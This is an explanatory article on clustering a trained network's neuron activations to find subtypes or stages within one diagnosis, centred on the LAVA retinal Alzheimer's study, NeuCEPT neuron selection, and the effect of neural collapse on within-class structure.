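# Clustering a trained network's neuron activations to find sub-groups within one diagnostic class

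## What the method does and the question it is meant to answer

Clustering a network's activations is a way to look for sub-groups among patients who share one diagnosis. It starts from a neural network already trained for a simpler task, usually separating images of patients from images of healthy people. For each patient, the analyst records the numbers that certain units in the network produce, then groups patients whose numbers are similar. The groups may correspond to something medical, such as stages or distinct forms of the disease, even though the training labels contained no information about either.

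The method is worth trying because diagnostic labels are coarse. Doctors long treated Alzheimer's as one disease. They now distinguish the usual form, which begins with memory loss, from variants that mainly affect behaviour, vision or language, as *MRI-based atrophy subtypes in a young memory clinic cohort* describes. The pattern of brain damage also varies. *Biological subtypes of Alzheimer disease* (Ferreira, Nordberg and Westman, 2020) pooled 24 studies that had divided patients by autopsy or brain scan. About 55% had the typical form, with damage both in the hippocampus (a structure central to memory) and in the outer cortex. In 21% the damage lay mostly around the hippocampus, in 17% it largely spared the hippocampus, and 15% showed little shrinkage anywhere. (The figures add up to more than 100% because they are separate estimates from studies that did not all use the same categories.)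 Patients also differ in how far the disease has progressed. *Revised Criteria for Diagnosis and Staging of Alzheimer's Disease* (Jack, 2025) describes a continuum that begins with changes in the brain while the person has no symptoms.

Like "Alzheimer's", other diagnostic labels cover different kinds of case. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) gives the example of "lung cancer", which includes solid and subsolid tumours, and central and peripheral ones. Training labels of this kind record only whether each image comes from a patient with the disease. As a by-product of training, the classifier's neuron activations may also reflect how patients differ from one another, and the method tries to exploit this. Activations can capture such differences in surprising detail. In *DDxBasis*, Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) merged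 five maturation stages of a blood cell into two training labels and still recovered the order of the five almost intact, though their classifier was built on a large general-purpose image network that had never depended on those labels.

### One image through one classifier

The standard example of the method is LAVA, a retinal study of UK Biobank volunteers by Yousefzadeh, Tran and colleagues (2024), reported in *Neuron-level explainable AI for Alzheimer's Disease assessment from fundus images*. Its classifier takes a 224-by-224-pixel map of the blood vessels at the back of one eye, stored as a grid of about 50,000 numbers. It does arithmetic on these numbers to predict either "Alzheimer's disease" or "normal control".

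The arithmetic proceeds in layers. A layer is a set of neurons that all compute at the same step, using the results of the layer before. A neuron is a small formula: it multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the total through a fixed function $\sigma$:

$$a_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i + b_j\Big)$$

Here the $a_i$ are the numbers from the previous layer, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and $b_j$ is the bias. In VGG-16, the off-the-shelf image network that LAVA uses, $\sigma$ keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. The result $a_j$ is the neuron's activation for this image. A different image gives a different activation, though the weights stay the same.

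VGG-16 is a convolutional network, so each neuron in its early layers takes in only a small patch of the image and shares its weights with neurons at other positions. As *Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis and Prognosis Using PET-MRI* explains, the neurons that share weights act together as a small filter that slides across the image and picks out a pattern such as an edge or a texture. Later layers combine these patterns, and the last one makes the prediction. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

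Each training image has a class label, here a diagnosis (or the lack of one) from health records. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps so that its outputs agree better with the labels. The clustering comes after training, when the weights no longer change.

The label constrains only the output. In an invented example with four patients and three hidden neurons, the output score is half of neuron 1's activation, plus all of neuron 2's, plus half of neuron 3's, and a score above 1 means "patient".

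| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.05 |
| Patient B | 1.8 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.95 |
| Patient C | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.25 |
| Patient D | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 2.00 |

All four score about 2, so judging by the output alone, they look like the same kind of case. But the scores for A and B come from neurons 1 and 3, while those for C and D come from neuron 2. This toy example proves only that different activations can produce equal outputs. We have to examine a real network to find out whether its activations differ in this way and what the differences represent.

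### Rows and columns

The three neuron columns of the table make up an activation matrix. With $N$ images and $M$ chosen neurons, the matrix $A$ has $N$ rows and $M$ columns, and the entry $A_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ for image $i$. Row $i$ is the activation vector of image $i$. LAVA's matrix has 200 rows and roughly 700 columns. Its 100 Alzheimer's images come from 61 patients, so some patients have more than one row.

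To group patients one needs a measure of how far apart two rows are, and the usual choice is ordinary straight-line distance:

$$d(i,k) = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{M} (A_{ij}-A_{kj})^2}$$

In the toy table, A and B are 0.3 apart, while A and C are 3.4 apart. Any reasonable clustering will pair A with B and C with D.

Finding sub-groups within a diagnosis means clustering the rows of the matrix (patients), but one can also cluster its columns (neurons). Neurons 1 and 3 are high for the same patients, while neuron 2 is high for the others, so one could put neurons 1 and 3 in one group and neuron 2 in another. These groups describe the parts of the network. Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, grouped hidden units this way, by how their outputs correlate with the network's inputs and outputs. The two analyses are easy to mix up because they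 share an algorithm and much of their vocabulary. Yousefzadeh and colleagues even caption their tree of patients as "neuron-level hierarchical clustering", although the tree groups images and the neurons only supply the measurements.

### The steps in order

1. Choose the layers and neurons. VGG-16 produces millions of activations for a single image, too many to compare usefully across a few hundred people. LAVA keeps "critical neurons", those whose activations carry the most information about the class label. The label therefore has a hand in the analysis from the start, even though the clustering itself does not use it.
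2. Record the activations. Run every image through the trained network once and write down what the chosen neurons output. This gives the activation matrix.
3. Embed the activation vectors, if desired. An embedding squeezes hundreds of columns into a few, by a technique such as PCA, t-SNE or UMAP. Some analysts cluster the squeezed version; others, LAVA's journal version among them, use the embedding only to look at the data.
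4. Cluster the rows. The usual method is hierarchical clustering with Ward linkage. Each image begins as a cluster of its own, and at every step the algorithm merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the total squared distance from cluster centres.
5. Cut the tree. The merges form a tree, the dendrogram, and cutting it at some height yields the groups. The height, and with it the number of groups, is for the analyst to choose. LAVA has seven.
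6. Compare the groups with outside information, meaning facts about the patients that were not in the images or the labels: scores on memory tests, say, or survival.

Methods vary at nearly every step. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) take the activations of the whole next-to-last layer, compress them with UMAP because they found that it improved the clusters, and then cluster each class separately. LAVA clusters patients and controls together in one tree and then checks who is in each group (three groups have only patients, three have only controls, and one is mixed). In a joint tree, some of the splits separate patients from controls, which the labels had already done, so fewer splits are left to separate patients from one another.

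*A Weakly Supervised Transformer for Rare Disease Diagnosis and Subphenotyping from EHRs* (2025) applies much the same steps to health records instead of images. The analysis takes the trained model's numerical summaries of patients who share one lung-related diagnosis, compresses them with PCA, and divides the patients into two groups with k-means, a clustering method that requires the number of groups in advance. One group, of 53 patients, had a milder course and lower long-term mortality.

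*An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* (Singh, Brima and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related method that replaces activations with relevance maps, which mark how much each region of a brain scan contributed to a network's prediction. It applies Ward linkage to these maps together with measurements of brain volume and thickness. In one of the two resulting clusters, about 3.3% of people a year progressed to a worse cognitive state, compared with about 10% in the other. Healthy people made up 66% of the first cluster and 17% of the second, so part of the gap probably reflects who was already ill. Any comparison in step 6 can have this problem when the clusters mix diagnoses.

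### What a group might be

Suppose the steps have produced a cluster of patients. It could be at least four things.

A cluster could be a disease stage, one of the positions a patient passes through in order as a single disease progresses. Or it could be a disease subtype, a distinct form of the disease that need not turn into any other. Young, Marinescu and colleagues (2018), in *Uncovering the heterogeneity and temporal complexity of neurodegenerative diseases*, make a useful distinction. People at different stages look different because they are at different points in time, whereas people with different subtypes look different even at the same point. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Alzheimer’s disease as a multilevel pathological network*, also require a subtype to be reproducible, relatively stable and clinically distinct, and a cluster taken straight from a dendrogram has not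 yet met any of these conditions.

A looser possibility is a sub-population, which is any part of a class whose members share some property, medical or otherwise. Sohoni and colleagues give an example from a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. The activations for the benign class separate into two groups, depending on whether a brightly coloured patch appears in the photograph. These groups are real but have nothing to do with skin disease. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) reports that the hidden subsets on which medical imaging systems fail are often technical, anatomical or demographic.

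The fourth reading concerns the network more than the patient. A mechanism is the internal route by which a network reaches a prediction, and two inputs with the same label may take different routes. Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *NeuCEPT*, started from two pictures that a network labels "goldfish", one of a single fish and one of a shoal, and asked whether the same mechanism produced both predictions. They treated the mechanism as a hidden variable that has a few possible values and shapes the activations, and tried to recover it by clustering inputs on their critical neurons. Sohoni and colleagues were already clustering activations within each class in 2020, but LAVA's version of the method, with its critical neurons, grew out of this idea about mechanisms. Vu, Nguyen and Thai also warned that activations may differ between two groups of inputs without the network using that difference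 to make its prediction, and this warning applies to everything built on their work.

A year later *LAVA* (Yousefzadeh, Tran and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the retinal study, applied the idea to patients, aiming to identify "sub-types and progression stages of the disease". My T. Thai is an author of both this paper and the earlier one. The clusters were now meant to reveal something about Alzheimer's disease that nobody had labelled, rather than to explain the network, as they had been in the goldfish example. They were also harder to check, because anyone could compare the goldfish clusters with the pictures, but a vessel map does not show at a glance which stage or subtype it belongs to.

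One of the clusters might contain the patients with the sparsest retinal vessels. These patients may be further along in the disease, have a form of it that damages small blood vessels, or simply be older. Their photographs may also have been slightly blurred, so that the software that traces the vessels missed the thin ones. The activation matrix could look much the same in every case, and several explanations can be true at once, since older patients may also be sicker and harder to photograph. The cluster may not even be a distinct group. Ward linkage returns a tree for any data, so the cut may have divided a smooth range from dense to sparse vessels at an arbitrary place.

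So step 6 has to establish what the groups represent, and not every outside measurement can do that. Low scores on a memory test, for example, would fit a late stage, an aggressive subtype or old age. Repeat examinations of the same people would better distinguish a late stage from an aggressive subtype, by showing whether patients move from one group to the next. A record of age and camera would help with the other explanations.

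## Choosing layers and neurons and recording their activations

Clustering can only find differences that are present in the activation matrix, so the choice of layers and neurons limits which sub-groups it can detect. Two patients' activations may differ clearly in one layer and hardly at all in another, and within a single layer only some neurons respond to the difference.

### Which layer

VGG-16 has five max-pooling layers, which shrink the grid of activations by keeping only the largest value in each small square. For a 224-by-224 image, the first of these outputs 802,816 numbers and the fifth 25,088. They are followed by two fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons each, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. As *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) summarises, early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to parts and whole objects. *Med-SegLens*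 (2026) describes a similar progression in a network that outlines brain tumours in children. Its early features were spread across the brain and followed the brain's outer edge. Middle features responded to the tumour and the tissue around it, and late ones almost only to the tumour. If patients differ mainly outside the tumour, the middle layers would probably be a better choice.

Depth can also make sub-groups disappear. In *Deep GONet*, Bourgeais, Zehraoui and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict cancer or no cancer from gene expression, the measured activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. Its six hidden layers shrink from 1,574 neurons to 90, and training pushes each neuron towards representing one known biological function. The samples came from 17 types of tissue, which were not included in the training labels. For each hidden layer, they built a dendrogram of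 the held-out cancer samples that the network had classified correctly, using the activations of all the layer's neurons. They used Euclidean distance and, instead of Ward linkage, average linkage, which merges the two clusters whose members are closest on average.

In the first layer, samples from the same tissue tended to cluster together, especially those from bone, blood and lymph node. This grouping was weaker in the second layer and weaker still in the third. In layers four to six, the clusters mixed different tissues. The last layer still had several clusters, which Bourgeais and colleagues take to mean that the network reaches the same prediction by different paths.

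This evidence comes from one network and relies on dendrograms coloured by tissue. The shrinking layers and the pressure to match known biology may also have contributed to the loss of tissue grouping. Still, clustering only the last layer would have produced groups that didn't reveal the tissues.

Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, found the opposite trend in photographs. They trained VGG-16 and another image network, ResNet-50, on broad categories, each made up of narrower ones that the labels left out. They then used Ward linkage to cluster held-out images within each broad category. In ResNet-50, the clusters generally matched the narrower categories better in deeper layers, though the match sometimes worsened from one layer to the next.

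The two results may be consistent if they depend on how clearly the input shows the difference between groups. Blood and bone already differ in the gene activity given to the network, so its layers can only keep or lose that information. Raw pixels separate kinds of object much less directly, so the network needs several layers to build features that separate them. Retinal vessel maps could fit either case. Overall vessel density is easy to measure from the pixels, but a subtle branching pattern might only appear in deeper layers.

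Differences within a class tend to shrink at the end of a classifier. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021), in *Intraclass clustering*, measured how much the training images of one class vary compared with all images. Averaged over 64 networks, this relative variation rose with depth and then dropped sharply in the next-to-last layer. They suspect that the network packs each class into a tight cluster in preparation for the final classification (neural collapse is the extreme form of this). Two other measures, which compare distances only within a class, did not drop. So the last layers may harm a joint tree of patients and controls, such as LAVA's, more than a tree of patients alone.

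In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) found that the differences within each class shrank mostly in the first layers of their networks, earlier than in the other study. The shrinkage then levelled off while the classes kept moving apart. The two studies used different measures, but in both, the classes end up far apart compared with the differences within them.

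More recent work often favours middle layers. In *Intermediate Layers Encode Optimal Biological Representations in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Civale, Semeraro and colleagues (2026) tested how well each layer of two models puts developing blood cells in order. This is the study closest to the problem of disease stages. In the larger model, a layer about 60% of the way through reached a correlation of 0.76 with the reference order, against 0.58 for the last layer. In the smaller model, the next-to-last layer was best. The best layer also depended on the task. The larger model's first layer was best for recognising the effects of switching off genes in resting immune cells, while its next-to-last layer was best for cells 48 hours after activation.

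*Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) similarly reports that the best layer for spotting unusual medical images depends on the type of image. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the last layer alone is rarely best. But most of this evidence comes from large general-purpose models that did not learn from diagnoses, so it is only a loose guide to a classifier like LAVA's. By contrast, *Combining pretrained CNN feature extractors to enhance clustering of complex natural images* (2021) recommends the last layer before the output for clustering photographs. Earlier layers sometimes did well, but their results varied more, and clustering them took about an hour instead of a minute.

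Another option is to combine layers instead of choosing one. Huang and colleagues, who were classifying blood-cell images rather than clustering them, let their method learn how much weight to give each of 12 layers. Most of the weight went to the middle layers, but the result never beat a plain sum of all 12. LAVA combines the five max-pooling layers and the first two fully connected layers. Yousefzadeh and colleagues write that this combination works effectively, but they put all seven layers into one tree, so we cannot tell which layers a given group depends on.

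### How NeuCEPT chooses neurons

LAVA's seven layers output about 1.5 million numbers per image, so most of the columns have to go. Its rule for choosing adapts NeuCEPT, the goldfish method of Vu and colleagues, which relies on mutual information. This quantity measures how much knowing one variable reduces our uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

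The mutual information between $A$ and $B$ is zero if the two are independent. If $B$ is a label that splits the images in half, the mutual information is at most 1 bit, and a value of 1 bit means that $A$ determines the label completely.

NeuCEPT works backwards from the output. Let $Y$ be the activation of the output neuron for the class of interest, such as "goldfish". In the last hidden layer, we choose the set of neurons with the highest mutual information with $Y$. In the layer before, we choose the set with the highest mutual information with the neurons just chosen, and so on back through the network:

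$$S_l = \underset{S \subseteq \mathcal{N}_l}{\arg\max}\; I\big(Z_l^{S};\, Z_{l+1}^{S_{l+1}}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_l$ is the set of all neurons in layer $l$, $Z_l^{S}$ denotes the activations of the neurons in $S$, and the size of $S$ is limited.

The formula scores whole sets because scores for single neurons can mislead, as *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) shows. Two neurons with identical outputs can both score high, though the second adds no information to the first. Conversely, two on/off neurons can each have zero mutual information with the class yet determine it together, for example if a case is a patient whenever exactly one of them is on.

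Scoring sets takes a lot of computation, however, because there are about $7 \times 10^{53}$ ways to pick 20 neurons from a layer of 4,096. Vu and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case of it would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof starts from one such problem, MIN-FEATURES. The task is to decide, given a table of yes/no features and a target column, whether there is a set of at most $k$ features such that no two rows agree on all of them but differ in the target.

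MIN-FEATURES asks whether some set of $k$ features determines the target. To turn this into a neuron selection problem, we treat the features as neurons, the target as $Y$ and every row as equally likely. We then pick the $k$ neurons with the highest mutual information with $Y$. They determine $Y$ only if that information equals the entropy of $Y$, and if it is lower, no other set of $k$ features determines $Y$ either. A fast method that always picked the best neurons would therefore also solve MIN-FEATURES quickly.

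Vu and colleagues get around this in two steps. The first uses the Markov blanket of a variable, which is the smallest set of neurons in a layer that makes the rest of the layer uninformative about that variable. The blanket of the next layer's chosen neurons would be the ideal choice, but finding it is also NP-hard, and estimating how so many neurons behave jointly would take an impractical amount of data. So they replace the next layer's neurons with the single output $Y$. Assuming that blankets are unique, they prove that the blanket of $Y$ in each layer lies inside the set that the full backward procedure would choose:

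$$\mathcal{M}_l(Y) \subseteq S_l$$

The full procedure would therefore also find any neuron that this shortcut correctly finds, though the shortcut may miss others. The layers also no longer depend on one another, so one can search each separately.

The second step estimates the blanket of $Y$ with Model-X knockoffs, a statistical technique for finding relevant variables. It generates an artificial copy of each neuron that has the same correlations with the other neurons but no connection of its own with $Y$. It keeps a neuron if it is more useful than its copy for predicting $Y$ by more than some threshold. The cases where the copy is more useful by that much indicate how often such a gap arises by chance, which lets the analyst limit the expected share of false picks.

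That limit can be loose. Vu and colleagues required a precision of at least 0.9 for a small digit-reading network but only 0.4 for parts of a VGG network, where up to 60% of the chosen neurons could be false picks on average. They had 10,000 test images and ran the procedure 50 times to get stable results.

This effort can find neurons that would be missed by selecting only the most active ones. The most active neurons for a class are often active for nearly all its members, so they reveal little about how the members differ. In the goldfish example, NeuCEPT found a neuron that was not among the most active but was on for one cluster of pictures and off for the other. A very active neuron also contributes little to the prediction if its outgoing weights are close to zero, as Bourgeais and colleagues point out.

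### LAVA's replacement

Yousefzadeh and colleagues kept the general aim but dropped the knockoffs, for two reasons. Vessel maps differ so subtly between people that the activations vary little, which makes it hard for any neuron to qualify. Knockoffs also involve inverting a matrix with a row and column for each neuron, which would have more than 600 billion entries for the first max-pooling layer.

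They turned instead to a technique from gene research, linear support vector regression with recursive feature elimination. The regression predicts the label, coded as a number, from a weighted sum of the activations in one layer, $f(z) = w \cdot z + b$. It ignores errors smaller than a margin $\varepsilon$ and balances larger ones against the size of the weights:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i |\xi_i|$$

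Here $\xi_i$ is the amount by which the error for image $i$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, and $C$ sets how heavily such errors count. The elimination step discards the 1,000 least important neurons and refits the regression to the rest. This repeats until 20 neurons remain, which takes about 800 rounds for the first max-pooling layer.

LAVA selects twenty neurons from each of seven layers in each of five models, which gives about 700 columns of activations. The models come from five-fold cross-validation, so each is trained on a different four-fifths of the images. A neuron selected in several models gets several columns.

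Yousefzadeh and colleagues say this approximately maximises mutual information because neurons with more of it are more likely to be selected. But a weight in a linear formula can be small even when the mutual information is large. In the example where a case is a patient if exactly one of two neurons is on, both neurons would get weights near zero. The regression would also tend to overlook a neuron whose activation is moderate in patients and either very high or very low in controls.

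LAVA also changes the samples and $Y$, which is less obvious but probably more important. Vu and colleagues used images of one class at a time, and their $Y$ was the network's graded output, which varies from one goldfish picture to the next. LAVA uses patients and controls together, and its $Y$ is the diagnosis. All patients have the same diagnosis, so variation in a neuron's activation among patients does not help it get selected.

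### What selection by label costs

Suppose there are 100 patients and 100 controls, and half the patients have form A of the disease and half form B. Three invented neurons are either on (1) or off (0):

| | On for | Mutual information with the label | Spread among patients ÷ spread among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron P | All patients, no controls | 1 bit | 0 |
| Neuron Q | Form A only, no controls | 0.31 bits | 1.15 |
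| Neuron R | Form A and half the controls | 0 bits | 1 |

Neurons Q and R both separate form A from form B perfectly, and P does not separate them at all. Yet selection by label ranks P first and R last. If enough neurons like P fill the 20 places, Q drops out as well. The clustering will then separate patients from controls cleanly but will not separate the two forms.

Selecting neurons this way removes a lot of irrelevant variation, because a trait that is as common in healthy people as in patients, like the one behind neuron R, is less likely to be part of the disease. But some traits that are common in healthy people may still distinguish forms of a disease, and the filter does not remove confounders that differ between patients and controls.

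Selection by label also makes part of the result circular. If we choose neurons because they separate patients from controls, then a tree that separates patients from controls is no evidence that the method works. With 800,000 columns of pure noise for the same 200 people, the 20 columns that best match the label would each differ between patients and controls by roughly 0.6 standard deviations by chance. Their sum, with signs flipped where necessary, would separate the two groups by nearly 3 standard deviations, enough to make them look like distinct populations. The effect would be weaker in real neurons because they are correlated with one another, but it would not vanish.

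LAVA chose its neurons using labels from the same 200 images that it then clustered. According to the supplement to the preprint by Yousefzadeh and colleagues, it also used the labels to build the graph that restricts which clusters may merge. So we should expect groups made up only of patients or only of controls even if the network has learned nothing about the course of Alzheimer's.

The differences among LAVA's patient-only groups are not circular in this way, but the choice of neurons still affects how to interpret them. Because the neurons were chosen to separate patients from controls, patients may differ on them mainly in how strongly they resemble a typical patient. This would produce a graded order that looks like a series of stages. The order could equally reflect severity or how easy an image is to classify.

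One remedy is to choose the neurons on one set of patients and cluster another, which removes the circularity but not the preference for neurons like P. Another is to keep every neuron in a layer, as Bourgeais and colleagues did. A third is to select for variation within the class. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer divide the standard deviation of neuron $n$ within class $C$ by its standard deviation over the whole dataset $D$:

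$$\frac{\sigma_{n,C}}{\sigma_{n,D}}$$

The last column of the table gives this ratio, which is highest for Q and lowest for P. They used it to study how networks generalise. It could also help choose neurons for clustering, but it would favour neurons that respond to anything that varies among patients, including the effects of different cameras.

### Preparing the activation matrix

Several practical decisions remain, and each can change which patients end up together.

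In a convolutional layer, each filter produces a map with one activation per position. The fifth max-pooling layer of VGG-16 has 512 maps of 7 by 7. LAVA seems to treat every position as a separate neuron, since it discards 1,000 neurons at a time and no VGG-16 layer has more than 512 filters. The drawback is that shifting a photograph slightly can change many neurons' activations even though the eye is the same. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer instead treat each map as one neuron and keep only its largest value.

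Another option is to take the average of each map. If one map has a 4 in a single position and zeros elsewhere, and another has a 4 everywhere, both have a maximum of 4, but their averages are 0.08 and 4. The average therefore seems better for telling sparse vessels from dense ones.

The next decision is scaling, because a neuron with a wide range can dominate the distance between patients. Take three patients and two neurons:

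| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 50 | 0.1 |
| Patient B | 58 | 0.1 |
| Patient C | 51 | 0.9 |

Before scaling, A is 8 away from B and 1.3 from C, so A pairs with C. But suppose that over all patients neuron 1 has a standard deviation of 20 and neuron 2 has one of 0.4. A difference of 8 is then small for neuron 1, while a difference of 0.8 is large for neuron 2. After we divide each column by its standard deviation, A is 0.4 from B and 2.0 from C, so A pairs with B.

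Rescaling is especially important when the columns come from several layers, because activations in one layer may be much larger than in another. But it also magnifies the noise in neurons that hardly vary. LAVA's published description doesn't mention any rescaling.

Nguyen and Kornblith scaled every image's activation vector to the same length, which improved their clusters. This scaling also removes differences in overall strength, so a patient with activations of 2 and 4 becomes identical to one with activations of 1 and 2. If a disease weakens all the activations together as it advances, the scaling would hide its stages.

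Dropout switches off neurons at random during training. If it stays on during recording, the same image gives different activations each time. Yousefzadeh and colleagues therefore prefer networks without dropout layers. That is stricter than necessary, because standard software turns dropout off in evaluation mode. Bourgeais and colleagues trained with heavy dropout and still obtained their dendrograms. Running one image twice and comparing the activations is an easy way to check that dropout is off.

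LAVA also places activations from five models side by side. Combining models may help because a single model's groups may be partly accidental. When Nguyen and Kornblith trained the same network repeatedly, the runs put images into very different clusters. But combining activations this way can count the same information several times. LAVA's five models all start from the same pre-trained weights, so a neuron selected in all five may supply five nearly identical columns, with five times the influence on squared distance. *Information-driven Fusion of Pathology Foundation Models for Enhanced Disease Characterization* (2025) deals with such overlap by removing strongly correlated features before combining several models.

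Finally, activations can depend on whether the network trained on the images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a network's last-layer activations clustered tightly by class for training images but not for test images. A training image may therefore look more typical of its label than it would if the network had not trained on it. LAVA's classifier labeled about 71% of held-out images correctly on average, so a model would classify many patients as controls if it had not trained on their images.

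LAVA passed all 200 images through all five models, and each image had been in the training set of four of them. About 560 of an image's 700 columns therefore hold training activations, and about 140 hold held-out ones. The image's cross-validation fold determines which columns are held out, so images from the same fold could look alike for that reason alone. Keeping only the held-out activations would not solve the problem, because different patients' rows would then come from different models. The cleanest approach is to record one model's activations on people it has never trained on. Bourgeais and colleagues had 4,462 test samples for this, but setting aside a fifth of LAVA's 61 patients would provide only about a dozen to cluster.

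## Why differences within a class survive training

A classifier can separate patients from controls perfectly without representing any differences among the patients. Training reduces the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels. Two patients who are both classified correctly and with confidence add almost nothing to the loss, however much their activations differ. Differences between patients could therefore survive because reducing the loss does not require removing them.

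Long training tends to shrink these differences, though, especially in the last layer. Whether clustering can still find sub-groups depends on how much the differences have shrunk and what remains of them.

### Neural collapse

In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho studied what happens when training continues after a network already labels all its training images correctly. The last-layer activation vectors of images with the same label kept moving closer together, towards the average of their class. They named this, along with some related regularities, neural collapse. The usual measure of the shrinkage is

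$$\mathrm{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and the two matrices are

$$\Sigma_W = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i}\big(h_i^{(c)}-\mu_c\big)\big(h_i^{(c)}-\mu_c\big)^{\top}, \qquad \Sigma_B = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^{\top}$$

Here $h_i^{(c)}$ is the last-layer activation vector of image $i$ in class $c$, $n_c$ is the number of images in that class, $\mu_c$ is the class's average activation vector, and $\mu_G$ is the average over all images. $\Sigma_W$ describes how activation vectors scatter around their class average, and $\Sigma_B$ describes how the class averages scatter around the overall average. The dagger marks the pseudo-inverse, which is used because $\Sigma_B$ usually has no ordinary inverse. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Multiplying by the pseudo-inverse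 works like division, so NC1 is roughly the spread within classes divided by the spread between them.

If collapse were complete, all patients in the class would have the same last-layer activation vector and there would be nothing to cluster. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes something close to complete collapse, a network that suppresses everything about an image except its class.

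But a tiny NC1 is compatible with clear sub-groups, because NC1 measures how large the spread within a class is and not whether it has any structure. Suppose the last layer has one neuron, with an average activation of 0 for controls and 10 for patients. Half the patients have form A of the disease and lie around 9.9, and the other half have form B and lie around 10.1. Within each form the standard deviation is 0.01, and controls vary as much overall as patients do. NC1 is then about 0.0002, small enough to look like collapse. Yet the two forms are 20 standard deviations apart, and clustering the patients alone would separate them perfectly.

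With only two classes, NC1 also leaves out most of the ways patients can differ. Two class averages define a single line, and the formula includes only the scatter along that line. If controls average 0 on neuron 1, patients average 10, and both average 5 on neuron 2, patients can range from 0 to 10 on neuron 2 without affecting NC1. A simpler variant, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B)$, includes scatter in every direction and seems the better choice for a patient classifier.

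*BioCLIP 2* (2025) reports that, in a model of plant and animal images, differences within a species remained in directions perpendicular to those that separate species. But the model learned to match images to text giving each organism's place in the tree of life, and that text contains far more information than "patient" or "control".

### Ten classes under five labels

The best-known evidence that sub-groups can survive neural collapse comes from Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, into five pairs (airplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks). They trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on the five merged labels until it converged. NC1 fell towards zero, and the last-layer activations formed five tight clusters, as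 neural collapse predicts.

Within each cluster, however, the two original classes remained separate. Yang and colleagues mapped the activations of each merged class into two dimensions with t-SNE, an embedding method designed to keep near neighbours close together. Each map had two well-separated groups, which matched the original classes. To measure the separation, they used k-means to divide each map into two groups, then trained a linear classifier to predict the ten resulting groups from the last-layer activations. On new images, the classifier identified the original class more than 93% of the time, about as often as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

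They also tracked the average distance between the original classes during training. Activations for images from the same original class drew together first, and the merged classes moved closer to each other later. At the end of training, an airplane's activations were still closer to those of other airplanes than to those of dogs. Yang and colleagues extended one run to 1,000 epochs (passes through the training images), up from about 350 in the standard run, and the airplanes and dogs still formed separate groups on the map.

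In a control experiment, Yang and colleagues instead split each original class in two at random, so the network had to learn 20 labels even though the distinction between the two halves of a class had no basis in the images. Early in training, the activations moved towards ten clusters rather than 20. Later, they came to reflect the 20 labels, although the two halves of a class stayed closer to each other than to other classes. So the early clusters came from the images, and the influence of the labels grew with further training.

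Sohoni and colleagues had linked the separation of sub-groups to differences in how accurately a network classifies them. In the merged CIFAR-10 classes, the sub-groups separated even without a difference in accuracy.

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about a much simpler network with one hidden layer. Its inputs come from four clusters, each consisting of a fixed centre plus random noise, and the centres are at right angles to one another. Clusters 1 and 2 share one label, and clusters 3 and 4 share the other. Let $h(x)$ be the hidden layer's activation vector for input $x$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ come from cluster 1 and $x_3$ comes from cluster 2, then after training, with high probability,

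$$\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert \ll \lVert h(x_1)-h(x_3)\rVert$$

The proof shows that each neuron's weights line up with the cluster centres more than with the noise in individual examples. Two inputs with the same centre therefore produce similar activations, while inputs with different centres do not, even if they share a label.

The theorem's conditions are far from those in medical practice. The number of values in each input must be much larger than the cube of the number of training examples. For 200 images, that means well over 8 million values each, whereas a LAVA vessel map has about 50,000. The theorem also covers only a limited number of training steps, during which the activations stay small. It helps explain how sub-groups form, but not why they persist once collapse begins.

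### Airplanes and dogs are an easy case

The CIFAR-10 experiment had two advantages that a study of patients lacks. Yang and colleagues told k-means to look for exactly two groups in each merged class, and each class did contain two groups of equal size. They also used the true labels to match each recovered group to an original class. Someone clustering patients doesn't know how many sub-groups there are, or whether there are any.

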